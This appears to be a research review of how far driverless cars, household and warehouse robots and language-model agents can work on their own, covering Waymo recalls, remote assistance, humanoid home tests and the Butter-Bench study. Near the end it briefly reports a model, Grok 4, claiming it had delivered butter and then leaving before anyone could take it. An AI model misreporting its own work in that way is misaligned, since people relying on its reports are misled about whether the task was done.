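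Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company updated the software again to keep cars out of closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

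California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited two incidents when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. Three cars had entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. On Interstate 280, another car had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. Popa dates the incidents to 5 and 6 November. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places both in the previous week, so the Burlingame cars may be the three that Waymo dates to 9 November. If so, they entered the closure after the latest update.

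The ban covers driverless testing as well as passenger rides, and it will last until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. On 19 November the company filed two more recalls, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported. They cover 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. At the end of November Waymo still had no permanent remedy for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways. It had responded to an earlier problem with standing water in a similar way, by tightening the weather limits on its service and updating its maps, according to NHTSA. Both responses reduce the risk by shrinking the operational design domain, but they don't make the cars any better at handling closed lanes or standing water.

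The other November recall concerned police directing traffic by hand. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions at a junction, then something temporarily blocked the officer from view, and there was a collision. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

The repeated failures suggest that Waymo's fixes didn't give the cars a general grasp of what a closure means. A person who knows that workers may be in a closed lane can apply that knowledge to a ramp sign, a row of cones or a line of slow patrol cars. Waymo's cars failed at ramp signs in April, at cones in May, and at cones again in the autumn after an update specifically for construction zones. Marcus's argument about unusual cases would lead us to expect these failures.

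But we can't tell whether the cars are getting better, because Waymo hasn't published how many closures they handled correctly. Eleven mistakes in 40 days would be a terrible record for 100 closures but a rather good one for 100,000. A fix could even have removed most of the errors while the number of freeway trips grew.

The failures also came in groups, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one car fails in a scene, the next probably will too. Human drivers vary more, so one driver's lapse is usually a poor guide to how the driver behind will do. Similar software also lets Waymo correct thousands of cars in a few days once it finds a fix that works.

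### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release from August.

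The software already included features to stop the cars obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. The August release changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour, and as a result it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way. The car then moved off. Waiting for a stopped school bus and keeping out of a bus's way are both sensible rules, but anyone who knows why the bus has stopped can see that the car should wait.

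Waymo knew of 12 citations for illegally passing school buses between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected cars. Waymo said the cars now performed better than human drivers in these situations, and it declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

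The cars kept passing school buses. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after the company had finished installing it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing.

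More recent evidence is better for Waymo. The last case to draw a new federal investigation was on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since that month, St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That period includes the summer holidays, and not every violation leads to a citation. Still, the original fault led to 12 citations in about seven weeks, so the change since March probably reflects a real improvement, though it took much longer than Waymo had announced.

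### How remote assistance works

One violation after the fix involved a person's mistake as well as the car's. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how, on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. Three cars overtook the bus. The Waymo sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the agent replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally that morning.

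Remote assistance is advice that a person elsewhere sends to an automated vehicle. The vehicle normally starts the exchange by sending a request when its software can't proceed or has low confidence in how to proceed. Waymo's remote agents don't continuously watch the cars. An unusual road closure, for example, might lead one of Aurora's driverless lorries to send a request (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

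The agent then looks at the scene through live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional view of its surroundings, and can replay recent footage, according to Waymo's 2024 outline of the system. The agent may answer a specific question, as in Austin, or suggest a path. May Mobility, another driverless-car company, told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its agents can also approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes outside its usual driving behaviour.

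The software keeps control of the steering and brakes, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the system can use or reject what the agent suggests. This protects well against advice that would send the car into something its sensors can detect. It protects less well when the software is unsure what a scene means. If it requests help to determine whether a bus is loading children, for example, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

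Remote assistance is also too slow to prevent an imminent crash. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for American centres, in which time a car at 30 miles per hour travels 2 metres, and about 250 milliseconds for centres abroad, in which time it travels 3.4 metres. The agent then needs time to understand the picture and reply, so the car has to stay safe by itself while it waits. If nobody answers, an Aurora lorry would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

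Agents also help after something goes wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo braking from 17 miles per hour hit a child who ran out between two vehicles near a school in Santa Monica. An agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*.

### The San Francisco power cut

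On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's software correctly treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent requests for an agent to confirm before they crossed. So many requests arrived at once that the agents couldn't keep up. Cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

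A queue of requests can build up quickly. If Waymo had 70 agents on duty, its figure for the following February, and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 requests a minute. If 500 cars sent requests at the same moment, the last would wait more than three and a half minutes, even if the agents had no other work. A car that stops at a junction for that long also blocks the traffic behind it, which may include other Waymos.

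The system works well when requests for help arrive independently, since a car needing help in Phoenix doesn't make another in Los Angeles more likely to need it. But a power cut makes hundreds of cars need help at once. Natural disasters could do the same, and in those conditions blocked streets can be dangerous.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early operations and was adapting them to a larger fleet. If the cars nearly always chose correctly before requesting confirmation, most of the delay was unnecessary. But the total doesn't show how many crossings needed a person's approval.

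### How much help the cars get

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet drove about four million miles a week. If its average speed was 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 of the cars were moving at a typical moment, or 23 for each agent, which is too many for one person to be secretly driving.

Even at this ratio, the agents could still give a lot of advice. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. The table shows how often the cars could request help if each request took 30 seconds.

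| Share of agents' time spent on requests | Requests per week | Average distance between requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,411,000 | 3 miles |
| 50% | 706,000 | 6 miles |
| 10% | 141,000 | 28 miles |
| 1% | 14,000 | 283 miles |

At 50% the average ride would involve nearly two requests, while at 1% only about one ride in 28 would involve any. The number of agents therefore rules out constant remote driving, but it doesn't show whether a car needs advice on most trips or hardly ever.

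In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote staff intervened. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. May Mobility argued that comparisons could mislead because its rate keeps changing as the technology improves and companies don't measure it in a standard way. That is a fair objection to ranking the companies, but a weak reason for a company to withhold how its own rate changes over time, which would show whether its cars were becoming more independent.

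Markey also found that half of Waymo's remote workforce is overseas, and that those agents need a local driving licence but not an American one. No other company in the inquiry used overseas agents. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, though Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's staff cited the school bus in Austin as a reason to doubt this.

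Some of the help people give driverless cars is purely physical. The gig workers whom Brooks mentions shut doors because the car has no arm to do it. Their work adds to the cost of the service, but it is poor evidence that the car can't make sense of the road.

### Tesla's cars

Tesla depends on people in a more obvious way. Its Full Self-Driving software for private cars needs constant human supervision, so it is Level 2. Owners have driven billions of miles with it, but we can learn little from those miles about how the software would drive alone, because drivers prevent some crashes it would otherwise cause, for example by braking before it runs a red light. In October 2025 the federal regulator opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had broken traffic laws, including by running red lights.

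Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and in January 2026 it started offering some rides without one. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, designed for driverless service, has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't drive it out of the way if its software gets stuck.

Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo says its service doesn't rely on this kind of teleoperation, and Aurora and May Mobility say their vehicles don't allow it. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles per hour a car moves 1.3 metres in that time, so the low limit makes sense. But teleoperation also means that a person may be driving in exactly the situations the software can't handle, and Tesla hasn't disclosed how often this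 happens.

The early crash record of Tesla's robotaxis is hard to interpret. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, counted 14 reported crashes by mid-January 2026 over an estimated 800,000 miles, or 17.5 per million miles. That is more than four times the human rate of 4.06 that Teoh and colleagues calculated, but the human rate leaves out minor contacts that people don't report. If people would have reported 22% of Tesla's crashes, the share in Teoh and colleagues' study, the comparable count would be about three, or 3.9 per million miles, close to the human rate.

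Even this comparison is very weak evidence. Three crashes in 800,000 miles are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 0.8 to 11 per million miles, so the robotaxis could have been far safer than people or far more dangerous. Most of the rides also had an employee on board who could intervene. By February 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving 800,000 miles with nobody at the wheel in less than a day and a half.

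### Engineering faults or missing understanding

Waymo's failures could be ordinary engineering faults in a service that mostly works. Its engineers found a specific cause for the first school bus violations, and the citations eventually stopped. During the power cut, its cars followed a cautious procedure that Waymo hadn't adapted to the size of its fleet. Human drivers make some of the same mistakes, as five did in Austin that morning, and on surface streets Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. Aircraft and medical devices are recalled too, and people don't usually conclude from this that they don't work.

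The less favourable interpretation is that people still supply the understanding that the software lacks. Brooks roughly holds this view, arguing that companies have redefined "driverless" to allow for remote help. The causes Waymo reported partly support this view. In the first school bus cases, the software prioritised keeping out of the bus's way over staying stopped. In at least some of the May cases, it may have prioritised avoiding another hazard over staying out of a construction zone. Engineers can correct each priority separately, but a driver who understood the purpose of the rules would need far fewer corrections.

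I think the freeway incidents are the best evidence that the cars lack something, but they don't fit the idea that people make up for it. Remote agents can supply judgement only when the software detects uncertainty, and a car that doesn't recognise a closure won't request help. The cars in Phoenix drove straight past the signs. Rabanser and colleagues found a related weakness in AI agents, which often couldn't distinguish their failures from their successes.

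The Austin case doesn't fully support either interpretation. The car correctly stopped when other drivers didn't, and then a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. Without that assistance, it might have stayed where it was. But the software was uncertain about a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms, which most adults would recognise at once.

Several undisclosed numbers would help to settle how much the cars rely on people. Markey asked the companies for two of them, the number of requests per mile or per trip and the share of requests in which a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. The second matters more. Waymo could measure it by recording what its software would have done before each reply arrived and comparing that with the reply. If the software was already right 999 times in 1,000, the agents would mostly be confirming decisions it could make alone, but if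 they corrected it one time in three, they would be supplying much of the judgement. A breakdown by type of request would show whether the corrections were concentrated in unfamiliar scenes.

Those figures would miss failures in which the car never requested help. To measure these, Waymo would have to publish how many freeway closures and stopped school buses its cars encountered, and how many they handled wrongly, before and after each fix. A comparable rate for human drivers would also help. That rate may be easiest to measure for school buses, because cameras on the buses already record every vehicle that passes illegally.

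The size of Waymo's remote workforce gives outsiders a rougher way to check how much its cars rely on people. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, which at the February ratio would need about 465 agents on duty at any time. If 70 agents could still do the work, each would cover about 286 cars, and it would be much harder to argue that the cars depend on them for everyday driving.

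## What robots can do in homes and workplaces

Robots that handle objects are much less reliable than driverless cars, especially in homes. In September 2026, in the best-documented test of housework in unfamiliar homes, a humanoid robot finished its task 56% of the time. In December, a San Francisco company that hires out humanoid cleaners still used a human operator for each one. But some warehouse robots already do useful work with very little help.

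### How a vision-language-action model works

Most of the leading household robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco robotics company, describes how it trained one. The company started with a model that had already learned to connect images and text from the web, so it had some ability to recognize objects such as a drying rack.

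In the next stage, the model learns to move by imitating people. They steer robots through tasks by remote control while software records the camera images, the joint positions and the movements they choose. Training then maximises the average of log p(a | o, ℓ), where a is a short sequence of recorded movements, o is what the robot's sensors registered just before, and ℓ is the instruction. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text in much the same way.

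Black and colleagues had only about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework, from about 100 homes. In the first phase of robot training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as fixed robot arms, laboratory tasks and captioned web images. Later, people told the robot what to do one step at a time, to give it examples of how to break a big job into small ones.

When someone tells the finished robot to clean a bedroom, the model first writes a smaller task, such as "pick up the pillow", and then produces the movements for it. It sends the robot 18 or 19 numbers 50 times a second to set the positions of the arms, grippers and torso and the speed of the wheels. *Household Help* explains that the company's earlier model produced movements in batches of 50 steps and took new pictures before planning the next batch. At 50 steps a second, a batch lasts one second, so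 a robot that misses a cup can soon try again.

A robot that learns only by imitation is unlikely to become better than the people it copies. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence added reinforcement learning so its robots could also learn from their own practice. The company says this raised the robots' success rate and the amount of work they got through.

### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested their robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. Wheeled robots with two arms put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and loose items in a drawer, with ten trials of each task. The robots succeeded fairly consistently, but the scoring included partial credit, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%.

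Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, set a stricter test for its Helix 2.5 model. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, it rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and collected no data in them beforehand. The robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys scattered around a living room, make a bed, or fold towels and place them in a basket. It got no credit for a partly finished job, and it failed the trial if a person had to step in for safety. Figure had already trained the robot on all three tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new to it.

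The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 blind trials (爱范儿, *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*, 2026). It made the bed 67% of the time but tidied the toys only 40% (Hart, *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*, 2026).

The 40% success rate understates how well the robot handles individual toys, because it has to get every toy right. If it handled each of 14 toys with the same independent chance of success, that chance would be 0.4^(1/14), or about 94%, which would also be its approximate score under the partial-credit scoring in the Physical Intelligence test. But an owner who wants a tidy room 99 times in 100 needs a robot that succeeds with each toy 99.93% of the time, which means cutting its failures per toy about ninetyfold.

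Figure's robot was also slow. In the company's videos, it tidied a room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). A person can fold a towel in 10 or 15 seconds, so the robot took at least five times as long. This matters less in a home than in a factory, since a robot can work while its owner is out.

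In a more ambitious test, Physical Intelligence examined whether a robot could do a task for which it had no direct training. *π0.7* (2026) reports the first signs that the company's model can combine skills from different tasks. A two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts with 80% success, although the company had collected no folding data for that robot. Experienced teleoperators did about equally well on their first try with the same machine, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM like generalization flaws included*.

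The same model cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer. Live in the Future reported that its training data contained only two episodes with an air fryer, neither of which involved cooking. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*, the robot succeeded 5% of the time in an early version of the experiment, and 95% of the time after a researcher spent about half an hour improving the wording of the instructions. So a low score can result from poor instructions rather than a missing skill. But a robot that needs such careful wording isn't yet much like a visiting relative, who could cook the potatoes after a casual request.

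### Demonstrations and measured results

Before its 30-home test, Figure had released several videos made with its previous model. *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids opening doors, hanging up clothes and making a bed in under two minutes. *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* shows a single robot tidying a living room. Viewers could not have predicted from these videos that a newer model would fail at a third of the beds and more than half of the living rooms in unfamiliar homes. A video shows that a robot can do something at least once, but not how many attempts the company made or whether its engineers had prepared the robot for that room.

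In October 2026, the Chinese company Unitree released a video of a humanoid robot lifting a car off a trapped person. *Media Monitor* noted that the video never shows whether someone was steering the robot.

In *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), Yann Rivière and Jean-Stanislas Denain of the research group Epoch AI reviewed the evidence task by task. They found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, and that few companies had tested whether a skill carries over to new objects and places. A robot running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 model, for example, had plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer, but nobody had shown a robot connecting cables inside the case, where it is harder to see and reach. Another DeepMind robot took about four times as long as a person to lace a shoe, and had not been tested on other shoes.

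Rivière and Denain judged that folding laundry and tidying were the household tasks closest to real use. Cooking was much further off. Robots had grilled meat and made a sandwich, but as of February 2026 none had attempted a complete recipe for a dish such as pasta or salad, so they were still far from making an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Benchmarks in simulated homes give lower scores than the companies' own tests. *X2Real* (2026) compared four robot models on tabletop tasks. One of them, built by the benchmark's developers, succeeded 53.9% of the time in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. Another finished fewer than 5% of its tasks but got about a third of the way through them on average. *WorldEdge* (2026) counted a task as complete only if every goal was still met two seconds after the robot let go of the objects. Five learned robot models completed none of the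 tasks they attempted, but a language model that directed ready-made skills completed 90 of 149.

These scores probably understate what the models could do in a real kitchen, because the models learned from real cameras and real objects but were tested in a simulator. The drop in scores under unfamiliar conditions is more informative, because the familiar and unfamiliar tests used the same simulator.

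### What customers pay for

Robots already do routine work in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks varied items out of storage pods and stows them at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that such robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Their surroundings make the work much easier, since Vulcan operates in an area without people and the warehouse can keep its shelves and bins the same from day to day.

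The amount of human help rises as the work becomes more varied:

| Robot or service | Work | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Vulcan | Picks and stows warehouse items | Deal with the rare items it can't handle |
| Boston Dynamics' Stretch | Unloads boxes | Bring the robot to the right place |
| Weave Robotics' laundry robot | Folds customers' clothes | Step in for about 8% of the running time |
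| Tau Robotics' cleaners | Clean homes | Operate every robot, with help from AI |

Weave's robot, which runs on a Physical Intelligence model, worked autonomously 92% of the time at a commercial laundry, according to the company's own figures, reported in RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Physical Intelligence says that remote specialists intervene when the robot needs them. At 92% autonomy, a robot would need about 38 minutes of help in an eight-hour shift. If no two robots needed help at once, one specialist could look after about 12 of them. Waymo has 43 cars for each remote agent, but its agents can't steer the cars.

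*San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour and usually sends two humanoids to each home. If that price covers both robots, Tau has $15 an hour for each operator before paying for the robots or the minivan that delivers them. The service is therefore unlikely to be profitable in its present form, though it may be useful for collecting training data. Gatsby, a rival that uses other companies' robots, launched in May at $150 per apartment.

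Humanoids also have a small presence in industry. Figure's previous robot worked ten-hour shifts at BMW for 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 parts, according to Sacra's *Figure's Deployment Data Flywheel*. *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026) describes a wheeled humanoid that packs orders and loads boxes. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

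Sales of humanoid robots are growing quickly, but they are a poor measure of what the robots can do. The market researcher Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, HumanoidMegaHub reported. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and other public venues, where a robot can be useful just by attracting attention. The humanoids that people can now buy for their homes still can't do much on their own. Tuesday Labs, a New York start-up, is taking deposits on a $20,000 robot that is meant to tidy rooms and water plants, but it doesn't plan to deliver any before 2028.

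### Brooks on touch

In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoid companies were collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla had said they would train robots largely on videos of people using their hands. But a video doesn't record how hard someone grips a glass, or the tiny vibrations that warn them it is slipping.

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, though she could still see and move her fingers normally.

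Brooks also draws on the history of machine learning. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all succeeded by learning from enormous amounts of data, but engineers first had to put that data into a suitable form. For speech, they could build on decades of telephone research into which parts of a sound matter to a listener. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch, so Brooks thinks developers don't yet know what to feed into the learning system. He also doubts that they are teaching the right thing. Robot models mostly learn which movement should follow from the current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

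Brooks concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He predicted in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that the dexterity of robots in real use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the gap "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025, according to Scientific American. Both have a stake in the answer, since Nvidia sells the chips that robot companies use, and Brooks's company, which sells wheeled warehouse robots, competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

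Figure has since added touch. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model that uses fingertip sensors and cameras in the palms. The Decoder reported that the sensors can detect a force of about three grams, and that the robot has unscrewed a bottle cap, taken a single pill from a box and pushed 5 millilitres out of a syringe. Figure calls these results early, and they are demonstrations without success rates, but they show that Brooks's description of Figure as relying on vision alone is out of date.

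Brooks had cited 15 "Olympic" tasks for humanoids, drawn up by his colleague Benjie Holson, that any eight-year-old can do. Physical Intelligence replied more directly in December 2025 by trying several of them, including opening a lock with a key, which Holson considered extremely hard without force sensing. Its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average, with less than nine hours of training data for most tasks. The robot with the key was about five times slower than a person, and the company didn't show whether it could open locks other than those in the demonstrations.

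A reader of Brooks's essay objected more generally that enough video might make up for the missing sense of touch. Sceptics once made a similar argument about language, saying that machines could never master it from text alone because words refer to things a computer has never seen or felt. Brooks concedes in the essay that language models surprised nearly everyone on this point. Another reader mentioned a woman born without touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that she couldn't reach into a bag and find the right object by feel.

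Teleoperation can help test how much touch matters. According to Brooks, a person steering a robot gets at most a tiny amount of touch feedback. If that is true of Tau's operators, a robot with good enough software could do any cleaning they can do, even without human-like touch. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 18 tasks on real robots, compares ten robot models with expert teleoperators who have more than 1,500 hours of practice and steer the same arms under the same rules. If the experts succeed at a task and a model fails, the robot's hands can't be the main problem.

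The evidence suggests that Brooks is right about some tasks and too pessimistic about others. Holson had pointed out that towels and T-shirts don't need much force or finger control, and that an error of a centimetre or so does no harm. Toys and bedding are similar, so Figure's 30-home test mostly avoided the difficulty that Brooks describes. In *X2Real*, robots almost never managed tasks that depend on contact, such as plugging in a charger or turning a screw. But the Chinese battery maker CATL says that its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, though in a factory with a known set of parts.

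### Falling robots

Brooks also thinks walking humanoids are too dangerous to have around people. Most stay upright by driving powerful motors very quickly, and when one falls, its legs can swing with a lot of energy. Small humanoids seem safe, but a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, so its limbs carry about eight times the energy at the same speed. Its body also falls from twice the height, so the fall has about 16 times the energy. Brooks advises staying at least three metres away from a full-size robot while it is walking.

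Someone who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied under the essay that factories can keep humanoids in separate work areas, as they already do with other industrial robots. That solves the safety problem in a warehouse but not in a flat. The commenter expected a version of Digit that could safely work alongside people to be ready within 24 months, by autumn 2027.

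Brooks had written that even the companies' own videos don't show people close to a walking humanoid. In one of Figure's September videos, a person hands the robot a basket, though the robot may have been standing still. A video in which nothing goes wrong is also poor evidence of safety. A robot that fell once every 1,000 hours would very probably not fall in four hours of video, but if it were used eight hours a day, it would fall about every four months.

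### Moving around ordinary homes

In the summer of 2026 Brooks wrote that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could get around "just about any US home", with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He dismissed the companies' videos as "humanoid theater" filmed on what amounted to movie sets, with wide, clear walkways and no other people. He has some authority on this because a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

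Figure had already claimed otherwise in *Project Go-Big*, saying that its robots could find their way through cluttered spaces after learning only from video filmed from a person's point of view. Its 30-home test, a few weeks after Brooks's post, provided much better evidence. The robot had never been in these real homes, and it had to walk through narrow spaces to reach both sides of a bed. Figure's chief executive posted four hours of video from the homes rather than just a short, flattering clip (Adcock, 2026).

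The Figure test shows that the robots can work outside a set, but it doesn't meet Brooks's standard. Rented homes are probably tidier than most family homes, and Figure's staff chose what to scatter on the floor. The three tasks took place mostly within single rooms and didn't test stairs. A household robot also has to cope with pets, children and objects newly left in the hall. The test is consistent with Brooks's predictions of a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026 and an expensive product no earlier than 2030.

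### The data gap

Robot companies have no existing archive of movements comparable to the text that language models learn from, so they have to create their own, mostly by recording movements in real time.

We can estimate the size of the gap by converting text into hours. Suppose a language model learns from ten trillion tokens, which is a modest amount for a large one. A person reads about 250 words a minute, or roughly 20,000 tokens an hour, so the text would take 500 million hours to read. The robot collections are tiny by comparison:

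| Collection | Hours | How many times larger the text is |
|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues' mobile robots in homes | 400 | 1,250,000 |
| *RoboCasa365*, human demonstrations | 600 | 830,000 |
| *RDT2*, hand-held device | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Figure's Index, one year at its September 2026 rate | 18 million | 27 |

*RoboCasa365* (2026) is a set of 2,500 simulated kitchens, which its developers consider one of the largest resources of its kind. They also generated 1,600 hours of demonstrations by computer. For *RDT2*, people carried a portable device around real homes and recorded household tasks without a robot, which is much quicker than teleoperating one.

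The estimate depends heavily on the unit. A robot that receives 18 numbers 50 times a second gets about 3.2 million numbers an hour, so 10,000 hours would contain about 32 billion. By that count, the text is only about 300 times larger. But a robot's arm barely moves in a fiftieth of a second, so most of those numbers add little information. The text is probably between a few hundred and a million times larger than collections recorded with robots or similar devices.

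Figure's Index is by far the largest collection, because it records people instead of robots. According to Tencent Technology (腾讯科技), it adds about 35 minutes of human activity every second, the equivalent of 2,100 people recording around the clock. Recording people is cheaper than teleoperating robots, but the data is less directly useful because it shows human hands and doesn't include the forces that Brooks considers essential.

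More varied data has clearly helped so far. Black and colleagues trained versions of their model on data from between 3 and 104 locations, keeping the number of examples the same. Average performance in unfamiliar rooms generally rose with the number of locations, and with 104 the model did about as well as one trained in the test rooms. But the robots improved more slowly with unfamiliar kinds of object than with new examples of familiar kinds, so training in more homes didn't remove the problem of unusual cases.

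Figure compared two versions of Helix 2.5 with the same design and task-specific data. The version first trained on Index succeeded 56% of the time, and the version with no earlier training succeeded 9% of the time. Figure also says that performance rose predictably with more Index data, as it does for language models. The experiment shows that training on human recordings first is much better than no earlier training, but it didn't test whether they work better than web images or recordings of other robots.

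These results favour Moravec's view that effort and computing power will close the gap in physical skill, but they also support LeCun's complaint that machines learn slowly. At its September rate, Index gathers as many hours of experience in two days as a 16-year-old has had while awake since birth, yet most 16-year-olds can tidy a stranger's living room at the first attempt.

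## Whether general-purpose AI models can handle everyday tasks

A robot may fail at housework because its hands are clumsy or because its software plans poorly. Researchers can test the planning separately by giving a general-purpose model a task that needs very little physical skill. They can also give it work that needs no body, such as running a shop or finishing a freelancer's project. A model with anything like ordinary adult competence should do reasonably well at both.

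### Fetching butter with a wheeled robot

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real settings, designed a robot test that required almost no manual dexterity. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), six language models directed a small wheeled robot built on the same kind of base as a robot vacuum cleaner. Ordinary navigation software avoided obstacles and found short routes, so the language model only had to choose actions such as driving to a point on a map, taking a photograph or sending someone a message.

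Many household robots divide the work similarly, with a language model planning and a vision-language-action model moving the arms. Companies usually choose small models for the planning, partly because large ones respond too slowly. Sharrock and colleagues instead used the best models of the time to see how good the planning could be.

The full job was to collect butter from the kitchen, deliver it to someone and return to the charger within 15 minutes. Five shorter tasks tested parts of it. Each model made five attempts at each task, and an attempt succeeded only if it met every requirement. Three people then did the same tasks with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the building's layout beforehand.

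| Task | Average of six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms the pickup | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole job | 27% | 40% | 100% |

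Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, succeeding in 12 of 30 attempts (40%), while the people averaged 95%. With so few attempts, Gemini's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%. The order of the leading models therefore means little, but the gap between them and the people is much too large to be luck.

The worst failures were in dealing with people, not in movement. When the recipient wasn't where the map showed, a person looked through the camera, saw nobody and asked where the recipient was. The models never did this in a combined 30 attempts. In another task, Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, then set off for its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have picked the butter up.

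Some successes were also less impressive than they looked. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% at planning a long route, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, even when walls were in the way, and the robot sometimes drifted around the corner after enough failed attempts.

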